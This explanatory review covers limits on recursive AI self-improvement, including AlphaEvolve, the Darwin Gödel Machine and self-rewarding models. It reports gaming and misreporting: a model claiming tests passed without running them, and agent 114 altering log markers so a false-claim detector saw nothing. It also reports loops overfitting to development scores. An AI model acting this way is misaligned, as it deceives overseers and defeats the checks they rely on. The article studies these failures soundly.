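# Limits on recursive self-improvement in AI: evaluation, memory, diversity and reward hacking

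## How a self-improvement loop works and what can limit it

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves itself or another AI system, and each improvement makes the system better at producing further ones. The idea is about sixty years old, but it remained theoretical for most of that time because no program could usefully rewrite another program of significant size. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can write prose and code, changed this. They now edit the software around themselves, generate their own training examples and run experiments on new models. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, assembled 1,250 papers on such work from 2024 to 2026, 74% of them from 2026. They also cite a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

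Most of these systems use a self-improvement loop. In each cycle, an AI system (the improver) proposes a change to itself or another AI system, an evaluator scores the change, and the loop keeps or discards it. The evaluator may be a test suite, a simulator, a person or another model. The improver is often an agent, which consists of a trained language model (the base model) and the code, prompts and tools that let it act (the harness).

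Four problems may limit such a loop. The evaluator may be unreliable, the loop may lose what it learned in earlier rounds, its candidate changes may become too similar, or the system may find ways to raise its score without doing what the score should measure.

### The steps of the loop

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind made public in May 2025, is a good first example because it has few parts. It improves computer programs, including some used to train AI models. A person supplies a problem description, a working initial program with markers around the code the system may change, and an evaluation function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The loop then runs by itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes it in six lines of pseudocode, which amount to the following steps.

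1. The controller draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt that shows their code and their scores. A language model replies with an edit: a block of code to find and a block to put in its place.
2. The controller applies the edit and runs the new program.
3. The evaluation function scores it. Users can set up a cascade, in which a candidate has to do well on small, easy tests before it goes on to expensive ones.
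4. Promising programs enter the database and the rest drop out.
5. The database serves as the memory of the loop, since later prompts draw on the programs and scores in it.
6. The controller draws another parent, and the cycle begins again.

The 2025 version used two models as the improver. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the faster one, produced many ideas, and Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer but better ones. Evaluating a single candidate could take on the order of 100 hours of computing, so the system spread the work over many machines to avoid delaying the next round for days.

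Step 4 involves choosing which programs to keep. A loop that kept only the best program so far would soon be refining a single idea, and it would discard ideas that start out worse but could end up better. AlphaEvolve therefore keeps a varied population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, mentions two techniques for this. In an island model, several groups of programs evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by traits such as length or complexity and keeps the best one in each cell, so an unusual program competes only with programs that have similar traits.

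People do more of the work than the list suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that steered it toward valid solutions. Gaps in a seemingly complete problem statement show up only when the first results come in. AlphaEvolve also needs tasks that a computer can grade, so Novikov and colleagues put anything that requires manual experiments outside its scope.

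### What AlphaEvolve has produced

AlphaEvolve became the standard example of AI output feeding back into AI development because of the efficiency gains Google reported in 2025. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that it produced a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small routine that a chip runs over and over) in the Gemini models by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Work on such kernels took days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert effort. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

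A year later Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the company's next AI chips. In two days it had found cache replacement policies (rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory) of a kind that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That run went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, according to *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026). All these figures come from Google or its customers, and neither post reports how many attempts failed.

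Independent researchers have had to study systems similar to AlphaEvolve instead. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve in mathematics, lists several open-source systems that followed it, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of these two and two similar frameworks on 16 tasks, with 100 rounds per run. In a typical run, the score made one or a few big jumps and was otherwise flat. The median chain from the starting program to the best program at the end of a run had only six steps on the mathematics tasks and four on the contest programming tasks, so most rounds went into branches that did not lead to that program. The most frequent edits tuned numerical constants. Edits that changed the program's structure, made it more efficient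 or brought in an outside library were less frequent but more likely to raise the score.

### What a loop can change

AlphaEvolve edits programs, but a self-improvement loop can have other targets. The most modest is a single answer, which a model drafts, criticizes and revises, but this improvement is lost when the task ends. A loop can also change the harness by rewriting prompts, tools or the agent's own code. It can add to a persistent memory, a store of records, skills or lessons that the agent keeps between tasks, outside its weights. It can change the base model's weights, the numbers set by training, for example by training the model on its own solutions that reached the right answer. It can change the evaluator, as when a research agent revises the rubric that grades its reports. Finally, it can take on the research process, with the system choosing and running experiments and designing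 the training methods for later models.

These targets differ in how long a mistake lasts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the model as slower and more stable than changes to the harness, which are faster and easier to reverse. But somebody has to notice a mistake before it can be reversed. Chen and colleagues point out that a bad revision of one answer lasts only as long as that answer, whereas a corrupted skill in a shared library will spread to the many agents that use it.

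The evaluator is the most delicate part to change, because the system relies on it to judge every other change. Chen and colleagues mainly distinguish between bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, and open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria by which it judges its changes. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about the bounded kind, usually with an automatic score and people who check the outcome.

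### When self-improvement becomes recursive

A self-improvement loop is recursive only if the changes it keeps make the system better at producing further improvements. A loop can improve a system for a long time without meeting this condition. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that separates weak from strong recursive self-improvement. The weak form raises performance inside a fixed framework, with diminishing returns, while the strong form raises the ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form. This distinction differs from the one Chen and colleagues draw. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, changes the part of itself that produces improvements, while the outside coding tests stay fixed.

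AlphaEvolve's faster kernel is a borderline case of self-improvement. The kernel speeds up the training of Gemini, AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with a stronger base model. The faster kernel can therefore help improve AlphaEvolve itself, but only to a limited extent. If a 23% speed-up of the kernel cut total training time by 1%, the kernel made up only about 5% of that time, and even a kernel that ran instantly would have saved no more than that 5%. Any further gains have to come from other parts of training.

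The case for expecting much more goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person would also be better than any person at designing machines. It could build a better successor, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ren and colleagues quote his best-known line: "The first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make." The argument holds only if each generation gains enough to produce a further gain of at least similar size, and it includes no method for a machine to tell whether its successor is better. In early programs, people made that judgment. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat built around 1980 to revise its own rules of thumb, owed much of its success to a user who removed the bad ones.

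The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict answer. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, on condition that it first proves the rewrite useful. The program contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment, and its goal. The goal is typically to maximize the expected sum of future rewards,

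u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ],

where r is the reward at each time step, t is the present and T is the end of the machine's life. A proof searcher goes through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. It stops when it has proved that making this rewrite now yields a higher u than leaving the code alone, and then it carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching on for something better. The proof therefore also establishes that waiting would not pay, and for this reason Schmidhuber can call the accepted rewrites globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

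To keep this guarantee, the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Gödel's theorem makes some such cases unavoidable in any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic, and a real machine also has to find its proofs within limited time and memory. This rules out almost every improvement of interest for systems built on language models, because nobody has axioms from which it follows that a new prompt or set of weights will fix more software bugs next month. Zhang and colleagues find that working systems rely on statistical estimates and benchmark results instead of proof. This makes the loops practical but also lets errors in, because a test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include, while a proof covers every case that the axioms describe.

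### The four limits

The first limit is the reliability of evaluation. One useful measure is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts as right. Even a seemingly low rate can do damage when real improvements are rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are real improvements, and the evaluator accepts all 10 along with 5% of the other 990, the loop keeps 10 good changes and about 50 worthless ones.

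The second limit is memory. A loop that does not record what it has tried, or records it in a form the improver cannot use, has to relearn the same lessons. In Pelleriti and colleagues' runs, about 30% of the lines of code the models added were byte-for-byte identical to lines deleted earlier in the same run. Some of this repetition is probably sensible, since a line that harmed one program may help another. But the repetition persisted in nearly every run, which suggests that a database of programs and scores preserves little about why a change failed.

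The third is diversity, or how much the candidate solutions, research approaches or training examples in a loop differ from one another. Selection reduces diversity, and so does using a single language model, which tends to propose the same few ideas. Once all the candidates are variations on one design, the evaluator has little to choose between.

The fourth is reward hacking, which means raising the score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. It is related to unreliable evaluation but is worse than random error, because a loop that searches for high scores also searches, in effect, for the evaluator's mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite work by Gao and others on reward models, which are trained to predict what people will prefer. As a system optimizes harder against such a model, real quality first rises with the score and then falls.

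All four are easy to miss if one looks only at the development score, which the loop uses to decide which changes to keep. Any working loop will raise this score. Finding out whether the system got better requires an audit, a check of the claimed improvement using tasks and a grader that played no part in choosing the changes. Pelleriti and colleagues did something close to this with ten problems from programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The loops had selected programs using public test cases, and the researchers rescored those programs on the private cases that AtCoder uses for judging. Two of the four frameworks had overfitted to the public cases on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points in the private test, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. The comparison covers only 30 pairs of run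 and problem, but it shows that a rising development score can accompany a real gain or a real loss.

### Which evaluators can be trusted

Chen and colleagues arrange evaluators in four levels by reliability. Formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, are the most reliable because by construction they do not accept a false result. Execution feedback is second and comes from running code to see whether it passes its tests or how fast it is. It is dependable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Learned judges, which are models that grade the work of other models, are third, and their own competence limits what they can recognize. Intrinsic signals, such as a model's confidence in its answer or the agreement among several of its attempts, are last. They are the easiest to obtain and the easiest to game. The lower levels cover far more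 kinds of task than the upper ones, so as people apply loops to essays, plans or research ideas, the loops increasingly rely on less reliable evaluators.

AlphaEvolve's evaluations are mostly on the upper two levels. Google required proof-like checks that the redesigned chip circuit still computed the same function, and a kernel's speed can be measured directly. When a user cares about a quality that is hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade it, and that part of the score belongs on the third level.

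According to Chen and colleagues, self-improvement has been demonstrated most strongly where evaluators are most reliable. They call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law, and acknowledge that checkers that are easy to run also attract more experiments, so the pattern may partly reflect where people have looked. A good evaluator is also not enough to sustain improvement. They describe a study by Lin in which a model trained on programming tasks with a checkable pass-or-fail reward first improved and then collapsed, sometimes to a success rate near zero. Even a perfect proof checker can confirm only that a theorem follows, not that it was worth proving.

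### How a limit can slow, stop or misdirect a loop

A limit slows a loop when improvements continue but each brings less, or takes longer, than the one before. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to some measure of ability and every later round adds 0.7 times as much as the last. The gains are 10, 7, 4.9, 3.43 and so on. After five rounds the total is 27.7 points, after ten it is 32.4, and however long the loop runs it never passes

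10 / (1 − 0.7) = 33.3.

With a ratio of 0.9, the ceiling would be 100 points. With a ratio of 1 or more there is no ceiling, but the kind of explosion Good had in mind needs a ratio above 1 or rounds that keep getting shorter. No real loop will have such a regular ratio, but the sum shows that a loop can be fully recursive, with every change helping to produce the next, and still level off. Slow evaluation and repeated mistakes also reduce the gain per month, even when they don't change the ceiling.

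A loop stops improving when no new candidate beats the old ones, or when the evaluator can no longer tell them apart, for example because every candidate gets full marks. Chen and colleagues report an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new content per round fell by 55%, and the later rounds mostly reworded the earlier ones. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get the models producing new content again.

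Misdirection is harder to notice because the development score keeps rising even though the audit score stays flat or falls. ShinkaEvolve's loss on the AtCoder problem is a small example. A larger one comes from A-Evolve-Training, a system that spent several weeks adjusting the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model with no person in the loop. Partway through, its candidates were setting record development scores, but the outside score it was meant to raise did not move. Chen and colleagues report that the system detected the gap and began to treat a high development score as evidence against a candidate. It could detect the gap only because it had an outside score for comparison. Once that outside score helps to steer the search, however, it also becomes a development score, and the next audit needs new tasks.

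## The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is a coding agent that tries to improve itself by editing its own source code. It is named partly after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests each rewrite on programming tasks instead of proving that the rewrite is useful. "Darwin" refers to its growing collection of earlier versions, any of which can be modified to produce new ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) assumes that repairing other people's software and improving one's own code take the same skill. If so, an agent that gets better at the programming tasks also gets better at improving itself, which makes the process recursive.

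### How one round works

The first agent in a run is deliberately simple. It combines a base model, whose weights never change, with a small Python program that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them entirely. Each round adds a new agent.

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, its collection of earlier agents that still work.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a software feature request.
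3. The parent implements the request in its own code, which produces a child agent.
4. The child attempts benchmark tasks and receives a score.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. It does not have to score higher than its parent.

Step 1 favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent has the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

where α is the share of tasks it solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves only 30% but has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to become the next parent. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw.

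The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real open-source Python projects. The agent gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Testing an agent on 60 tasks costs about $350, so the DGM tests in stages. A new agent attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% of these 60 and rank among the top two in the archive attempt another 140, for a total of 200. Most scores in the archive are therefore rough. If an agent's true success rate is 50%, chance typically moves its score by about 6 percentage points in either direction on 60 tasks and by 3.5 on 200.

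The agent could rewrite its harness, meaning its tools, prompts and workflow. It could not change the base model, the benchmark, the diagnosis by o1, or the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues left out retraining the base model because of its cost, and they fixed those rules because searching for better ones could take exponentially more computing. Because o1 saw the hidden tests of the task it was diagnosing, answers could have leaked into the agents' code. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes by hand and report no sign of this.

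### What 80 rounds achieved

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Every agent in it ran on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The DGM's result roughly matched that of the best human-designed open-source agent using the same model, which solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. By February 2026 the best systems had reached 80.9% on the benchmark, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Zhang and colleagues note that newer models can handle current coding benchmarks with simpler harnesses, so the same edits might help less today.

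The DGM's edits let its agents view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. Other edits had agents attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and use another model to pick the best result. The text-replacement tool first appeared in agent 24, and many later improvements built on that agent.

A second run used Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, with OpenAI's o3-mini (early 2025) attempting the tasks. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used. There the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points instead of 24. Some shrinkage is expected, because the top scorer among dozens of agents on a 50-task test probably owes part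 of its score to luck. The search used all 200 SWE-bench tasks to select agents, so the 50.0% score on that benchmark has had no such correction.

Testing the agents on benchmarks they did not evolve on is a stricter check. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The benefit was smaller in the other direction. The Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent.

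Zhang and colleagues also tested the finished agents with other base models. On SWE-bench, replacing the original agent with the best evolved one raised o3-mini's score from 23.0% to 33.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved agent raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count the Polyglot results, too, as evidence that the improvements carry over between models, but gains of little more than a point are weak evidence. With the original agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored more than twice as high on Polyglot as o3-mini did, so much of the improvement in the Polyglot run may have come from fixing difficulties particular to o3-mini.

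### How much came from diversity and how much from self-modification

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the design mattered by running versions of the DGM with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores below are for the 50 tasks that guided the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
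| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The second row shows the system without recursion. The loop still produces and tests new agents, but the original agent writes all of them, so agents that are better at coding never write later ones. This version still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, mostly in the early rounds. Self-modification accounts for the other 11.

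The version without an archive gained only 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, but it lacked both diversity and the ability to reject a bad change. Any child that could still edit code replaced its parent, however badly it scored, and the next round had to build on it. The version that always branched from the best agent is a fairer test of diversity. It avoided bad parents but concentrated on one line of descent, and it ended about 10 points below the full DGM on SWE-bench and 8 below on Polyglot. By this measure, diversity and self-modification contributed about equally.

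The history of the best SWE-bench agent shows how diversity can help. At rounds 4 and 56, an agent in its lineage scored lower than its parent. A search that always built on the highest-scoring agent would have abandoned the lineage at either point. The DGM kept the weaker agents in its archive, later selected them as parents, and reached an agent that beat all its predecessors. A change that lowers the score at first can be useful once another change complements it. The tests are noisy, though, so a drop may also have been partly bad luck, in which case the archive helped by keeping a good agent despite its low score.

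The share of child agents that could still edit code is more direct evidence about the improver. It was 51.3% in the full DGM and 32.5% in each of two reduced versions, one without self-modification and one without the archive. More of the full DGM's rounds therefore produced an agent the search could use.

These results come from few runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the full DGM three times on Polyglot and got a mean of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that the Polyglot result is stable. They report no repeats for the reduced versions or for SWE-bench. The comparison also matches the versions on number of rounds but not on cost. On SWE-bench, the runs without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each, less than half as much as the full run.

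### An agent that hid the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to fix a specific fault. When its input got very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

The researchers built a detector for this. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its program wrote special markers into the log. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding false claims. If it made none, it could earn up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

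Over 150 rounds, the DGM found two promising agents. Agent 96 made real improvements and scored 1.67. Its lineage had first improved the records of tool use and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. Despite instructions to leave the markers in the log alone, it had replaced them with a different format, so the model could still make false claims and the detector would find no markers.

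This reward hacking occurred even though the evaluator stayed fixed. The agent could not see or edit the scoring code, but that code relied on logs the agent produced. An outside evaluator is not independent if the system it grades controls the evidence. Zhang and colleagues report, without giving rates, that such hacking was more frequent when agents could see the code that checked for false claims, but it still occurred when that code was hidden.

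If the loop had returned its highest scorer, it would have returned agent 114. No one had to approve a change before it entered the archive. The design relied instead on isolated computing environments, time limits and a record of every code change, which people could inspect. The record was useful here because the hack is a short, readable edit. A longer chain of less obvious edits would be harder to check.

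### Does a better coder make a better improver?

The DGM chooses parents largely by benchmark score, which makes sense only if high-scoring agents tend to have high-scoring descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this on completed runs by comparing the score the search had used for each agent with the best score among its descendants. For the DGM on 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.285 with more weight on agents that had more test results, and 0.406 with equal weights. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for about 8% and 16% of the variation in its best descendant's score. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383 and 0.357.

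So the assumption has some support, but a parent's score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The true link may be even weaker than the measured correlation. The DGM favours high scorers, so they tend to have more descendants, and the best of many will tend to beat the best of a few. This would push the correlation up even if high scorers were no better at improving code.

Their alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), judges a parent by its family. It borrows the idea of a clade, an ancestor with all its descendants, from the biologist Julian Huxley. An agent's value as a parent is the number of tasks that it and its descendants have solved, divided by the number they have attempted:

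value = clade successes / (clade successes + clade failures).

Suppose agents A and B and their children are each tested on 60 tasks. A solves 30 and its two children solve 24 and 21, so its value is 75/180, or 42%. B solves only 24, but its two children solve 33 and 36, so its value is 93/180, or 52%. HGM favours B, whereas the DGM's score term would favour A. To choose which agent to expand, HGM draws a random estimate of each agent's true value and picks the agent with the highest estimate. The estimates vary more for agents with fewer test results, so a little-tested agent can be chosen even if its measured value is not the highest. HGM also chooses after every task whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so an agent that keeps failing does not use up a fixed batch of tests.

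Wang and colleagues prove that a system could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine if it knew in advance how good each agent's best eventual descendant would be. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that searching for proofs uses no resources, and that only the final agent matters. HGM has to estimate how good the best descendant will be from the descendants that exist so far. To test this estimate, they removed the branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate would not include the score it was meant to predict. The estimate correlated with the best later score at 0.778 with weighting and 0.512 without. The unweighted correlation is modestly higher than the DGM's 0.406.

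A direct comparison also started both systems from the same agent and gave each 800 task attempts. On the 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM improved from 40% to 56.7% and the DGM to 53.3%. This is a difference of two tasks, too small to mean much by itself. HGM more clearly saved processor time, using 517 hours compared with the DGM's 1,231.

Wang and colleagues then ran HGM for 8,000 attempts on all of SWE-bench Verified, using GPT-5 mini, and the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not seen, the same agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the agent the search started from. As with the DGM on Polyglot, the gain carried over to new tasks but was smaller, at 5.3 points instead of 8.2. A leading human-designed agent using the same model scored 39.6% on those tasks.

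### Making the improvement step editable

HGM changes how the search chooses parents. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object instead to the DGM's fixed diagnosis step, which tells an agent what to improve. That step is hand-designed for coding, and the agent cannot revise it. They also doubt that, outside coding, an agent that is good at its task is also good at improving itself. For instance, getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own program.

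A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies the program. The meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself, including how it analyses failures and decides what to change. In the experiments, hyperagents added features such as persistent memory and a record of earlier versions' performance. The base model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. A later related system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, focuses on the evaluator.

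This extra freedom made little difference on coding. Over five runs, the median score on full Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. It mattered more outside coding, as in a task to predict whether a machine learning conference had accepted a paper. The median test score was 0.710 for hyperagents, 0.630 for an existing human-designed reviewer and 0.0 for the unmodified DGM. The zero exaggerates the difference, because the starting agent scored zero just for answering in the wrong format. After people rewrote the DGM's diagnosis step for this task, it scored 0.590, and its difference from the hyperagents was not statistically significant. Hyperagents therefore automated an adaptation that people had to make by hand for the DGM, but the experiment does not show that they did it better.

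The most direct test of an improver is to freeze it, give it a weak agent and measure how much it can improve that agent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this for 50 rounds on a new task, which was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original meta agent produced a median gain of zero. Agents from the adapted DGM runs also produced almost no gain, although they had become much better at their own tasks. This is further evidence that an agent can get better at a task without getting better at improving agents. Hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced large gains, and nearly all of them came from the meta agent. Here too the weak agent started at zero because of its output format, so part of what carried over may have been the ability to notice and fix such faults. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim that the improvement accelerates or can continue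 without limit.

### Flaws in the benchmark

All the SWE-bench results depend on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that its publisher, OpenAI, has since stopped using. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of its tasks that the o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which make up 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

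OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen some of the tasks in training, since each could reproduce parts of an original fix or description from memory. Four of the six tasks that OpenAI gives as examples of these problems are among the 200 on which the DGM tested its best agents. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not clearly ask for.

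Neither bad tests nor memorized answers can easily explain the DGM's rise from 20% to 50%, because a test that rejects correct solutions hurts the first agent as well as the last, and both ran on the same frozen model. A better harness could still have helped the model use answers it had memorized, and OpenAI did not check Claude 3.5 Sonnet for memorized answers. Bad tests can also misdirect selection by penalizing an agent for a sound repair and rewarding one that happens to guess the expected name.

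OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it could find tests that reject right answers but was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones. The false-positive rate therefore remains unknown, and it matters more than the false-negative rate for a loop that searches for high scores. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that benchmark too and estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

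## Models that judge their own work

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors could compare coding agents because the tasks came with tests. Essays, research papers and legal reviews have no such tests, and people cannot grade the thousands of candidates that a loop produces. Loops for this kind of work usually use a language model as the evaluator, often the same one that produced the work. That model may overlook the same mistakes when it grades as when it writes. A stronger judge would help, but none exists when the loop is trying to improve one of the strongest models.

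### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on its own ratings of its responses. The usual method at the time was to train a separate reward model on human ratings and then freeze it, so it could not improve along with the model it graded. Yuan and colleagues used one model both to respond and to judge, hoping that each round of training would improve its judging as well as its responses.

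1. A fixed model wrote new prompts in imitation of human-written ones.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
3. It graded each answer from 0 to 5, adding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. It did this three times and averaged the grades.
4. Training made the model more likely to produce the answer with the highest grade and less likely to produce the one with the lowest. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works directly on such pairs.

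The loop still needed people at the start, when the model learned to follow instructions from 3,200 human-written examples and to judge answers from another 1,630 examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues kept a grading example only if its ranking of the answers matched the human ranking. The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.94% to 20.44% over two rounds of training on its own verdicts. It did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also expected the gains to level off.

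A follow-up called Meta-Rewarding tried to improve the judge by having the model also grade its own gradings and train on the results. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a judge that stops improving gives less useful feedback and makes reward hacking more likely. Even with Meta-Rewarding, the information about which answers are good still comes from the model itself.

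### The gap between producing and checking answers

Self-training of this kind assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this assumption into something measurable. Their generation-verification gap is the average quality of a model's answers after the model has filtered them with its own scores, minus their average quality before:

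generation-verification gap = quality after filtering − quality before filtering.

Suppose a model answers one question 100 times, gets it right 40 times, and then judges its own answers. If it accepts 30 of the 40 right answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones, 30 of the 45 accepted answers are right, or 67%. The gap between this and the original 40% is 27 percentage points. If it instead accepts 30 right answers and 45 wrong ones, it has accepted three-quarters of each, so the accepted answers are still 40% right and the gap is zero. If training makes the next model reproduce the accepted answers faithfully, its accuracy rises by about the size of the gap.

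Song and colleagues measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems. Small models such as Llama 2 7B could solve some of the problems, but their gap was zero or less with nearly every method of checking. With some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with the amount of computing used to train the model. This suggests that larger models can learn more from their own verdicts.

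Song and colleagues had one model check another's answers and measured how much accuracy improved when the answers the checker rated highly were favored. This improvement, called the generation-verification gap, grew with the ability of the checker and shrank with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. Successful self-improvement therefore makes a model's answers harder to check. With repeated self-training, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds, at a rate that did not depend on model size, and the answers became less varied.

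### Training a model on its own verdicts

A shrinking gap would stop a loop, but Zhou (2026) found in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that it can also misdirect one. The experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then judged them without seeing the correct solutions. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

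Zhou turned off Qwen3's ability to reason at length before answering and required a short, structured reply. This kept accuracy near 20% on problems the model can mostly solve when it reasons, which left many wrong answers for the judge to accept or reject.

Zhou measured the model's true accuracy with a hidden audit, which compared its answers to 1,319 separate questions with the known solutions. The solutions never appeared in a prompt to the model or its judge, and the results never influenced training. Over two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged across three runs, while true accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the acceptance rate stayed near 0.9 and accuracy remained flat.

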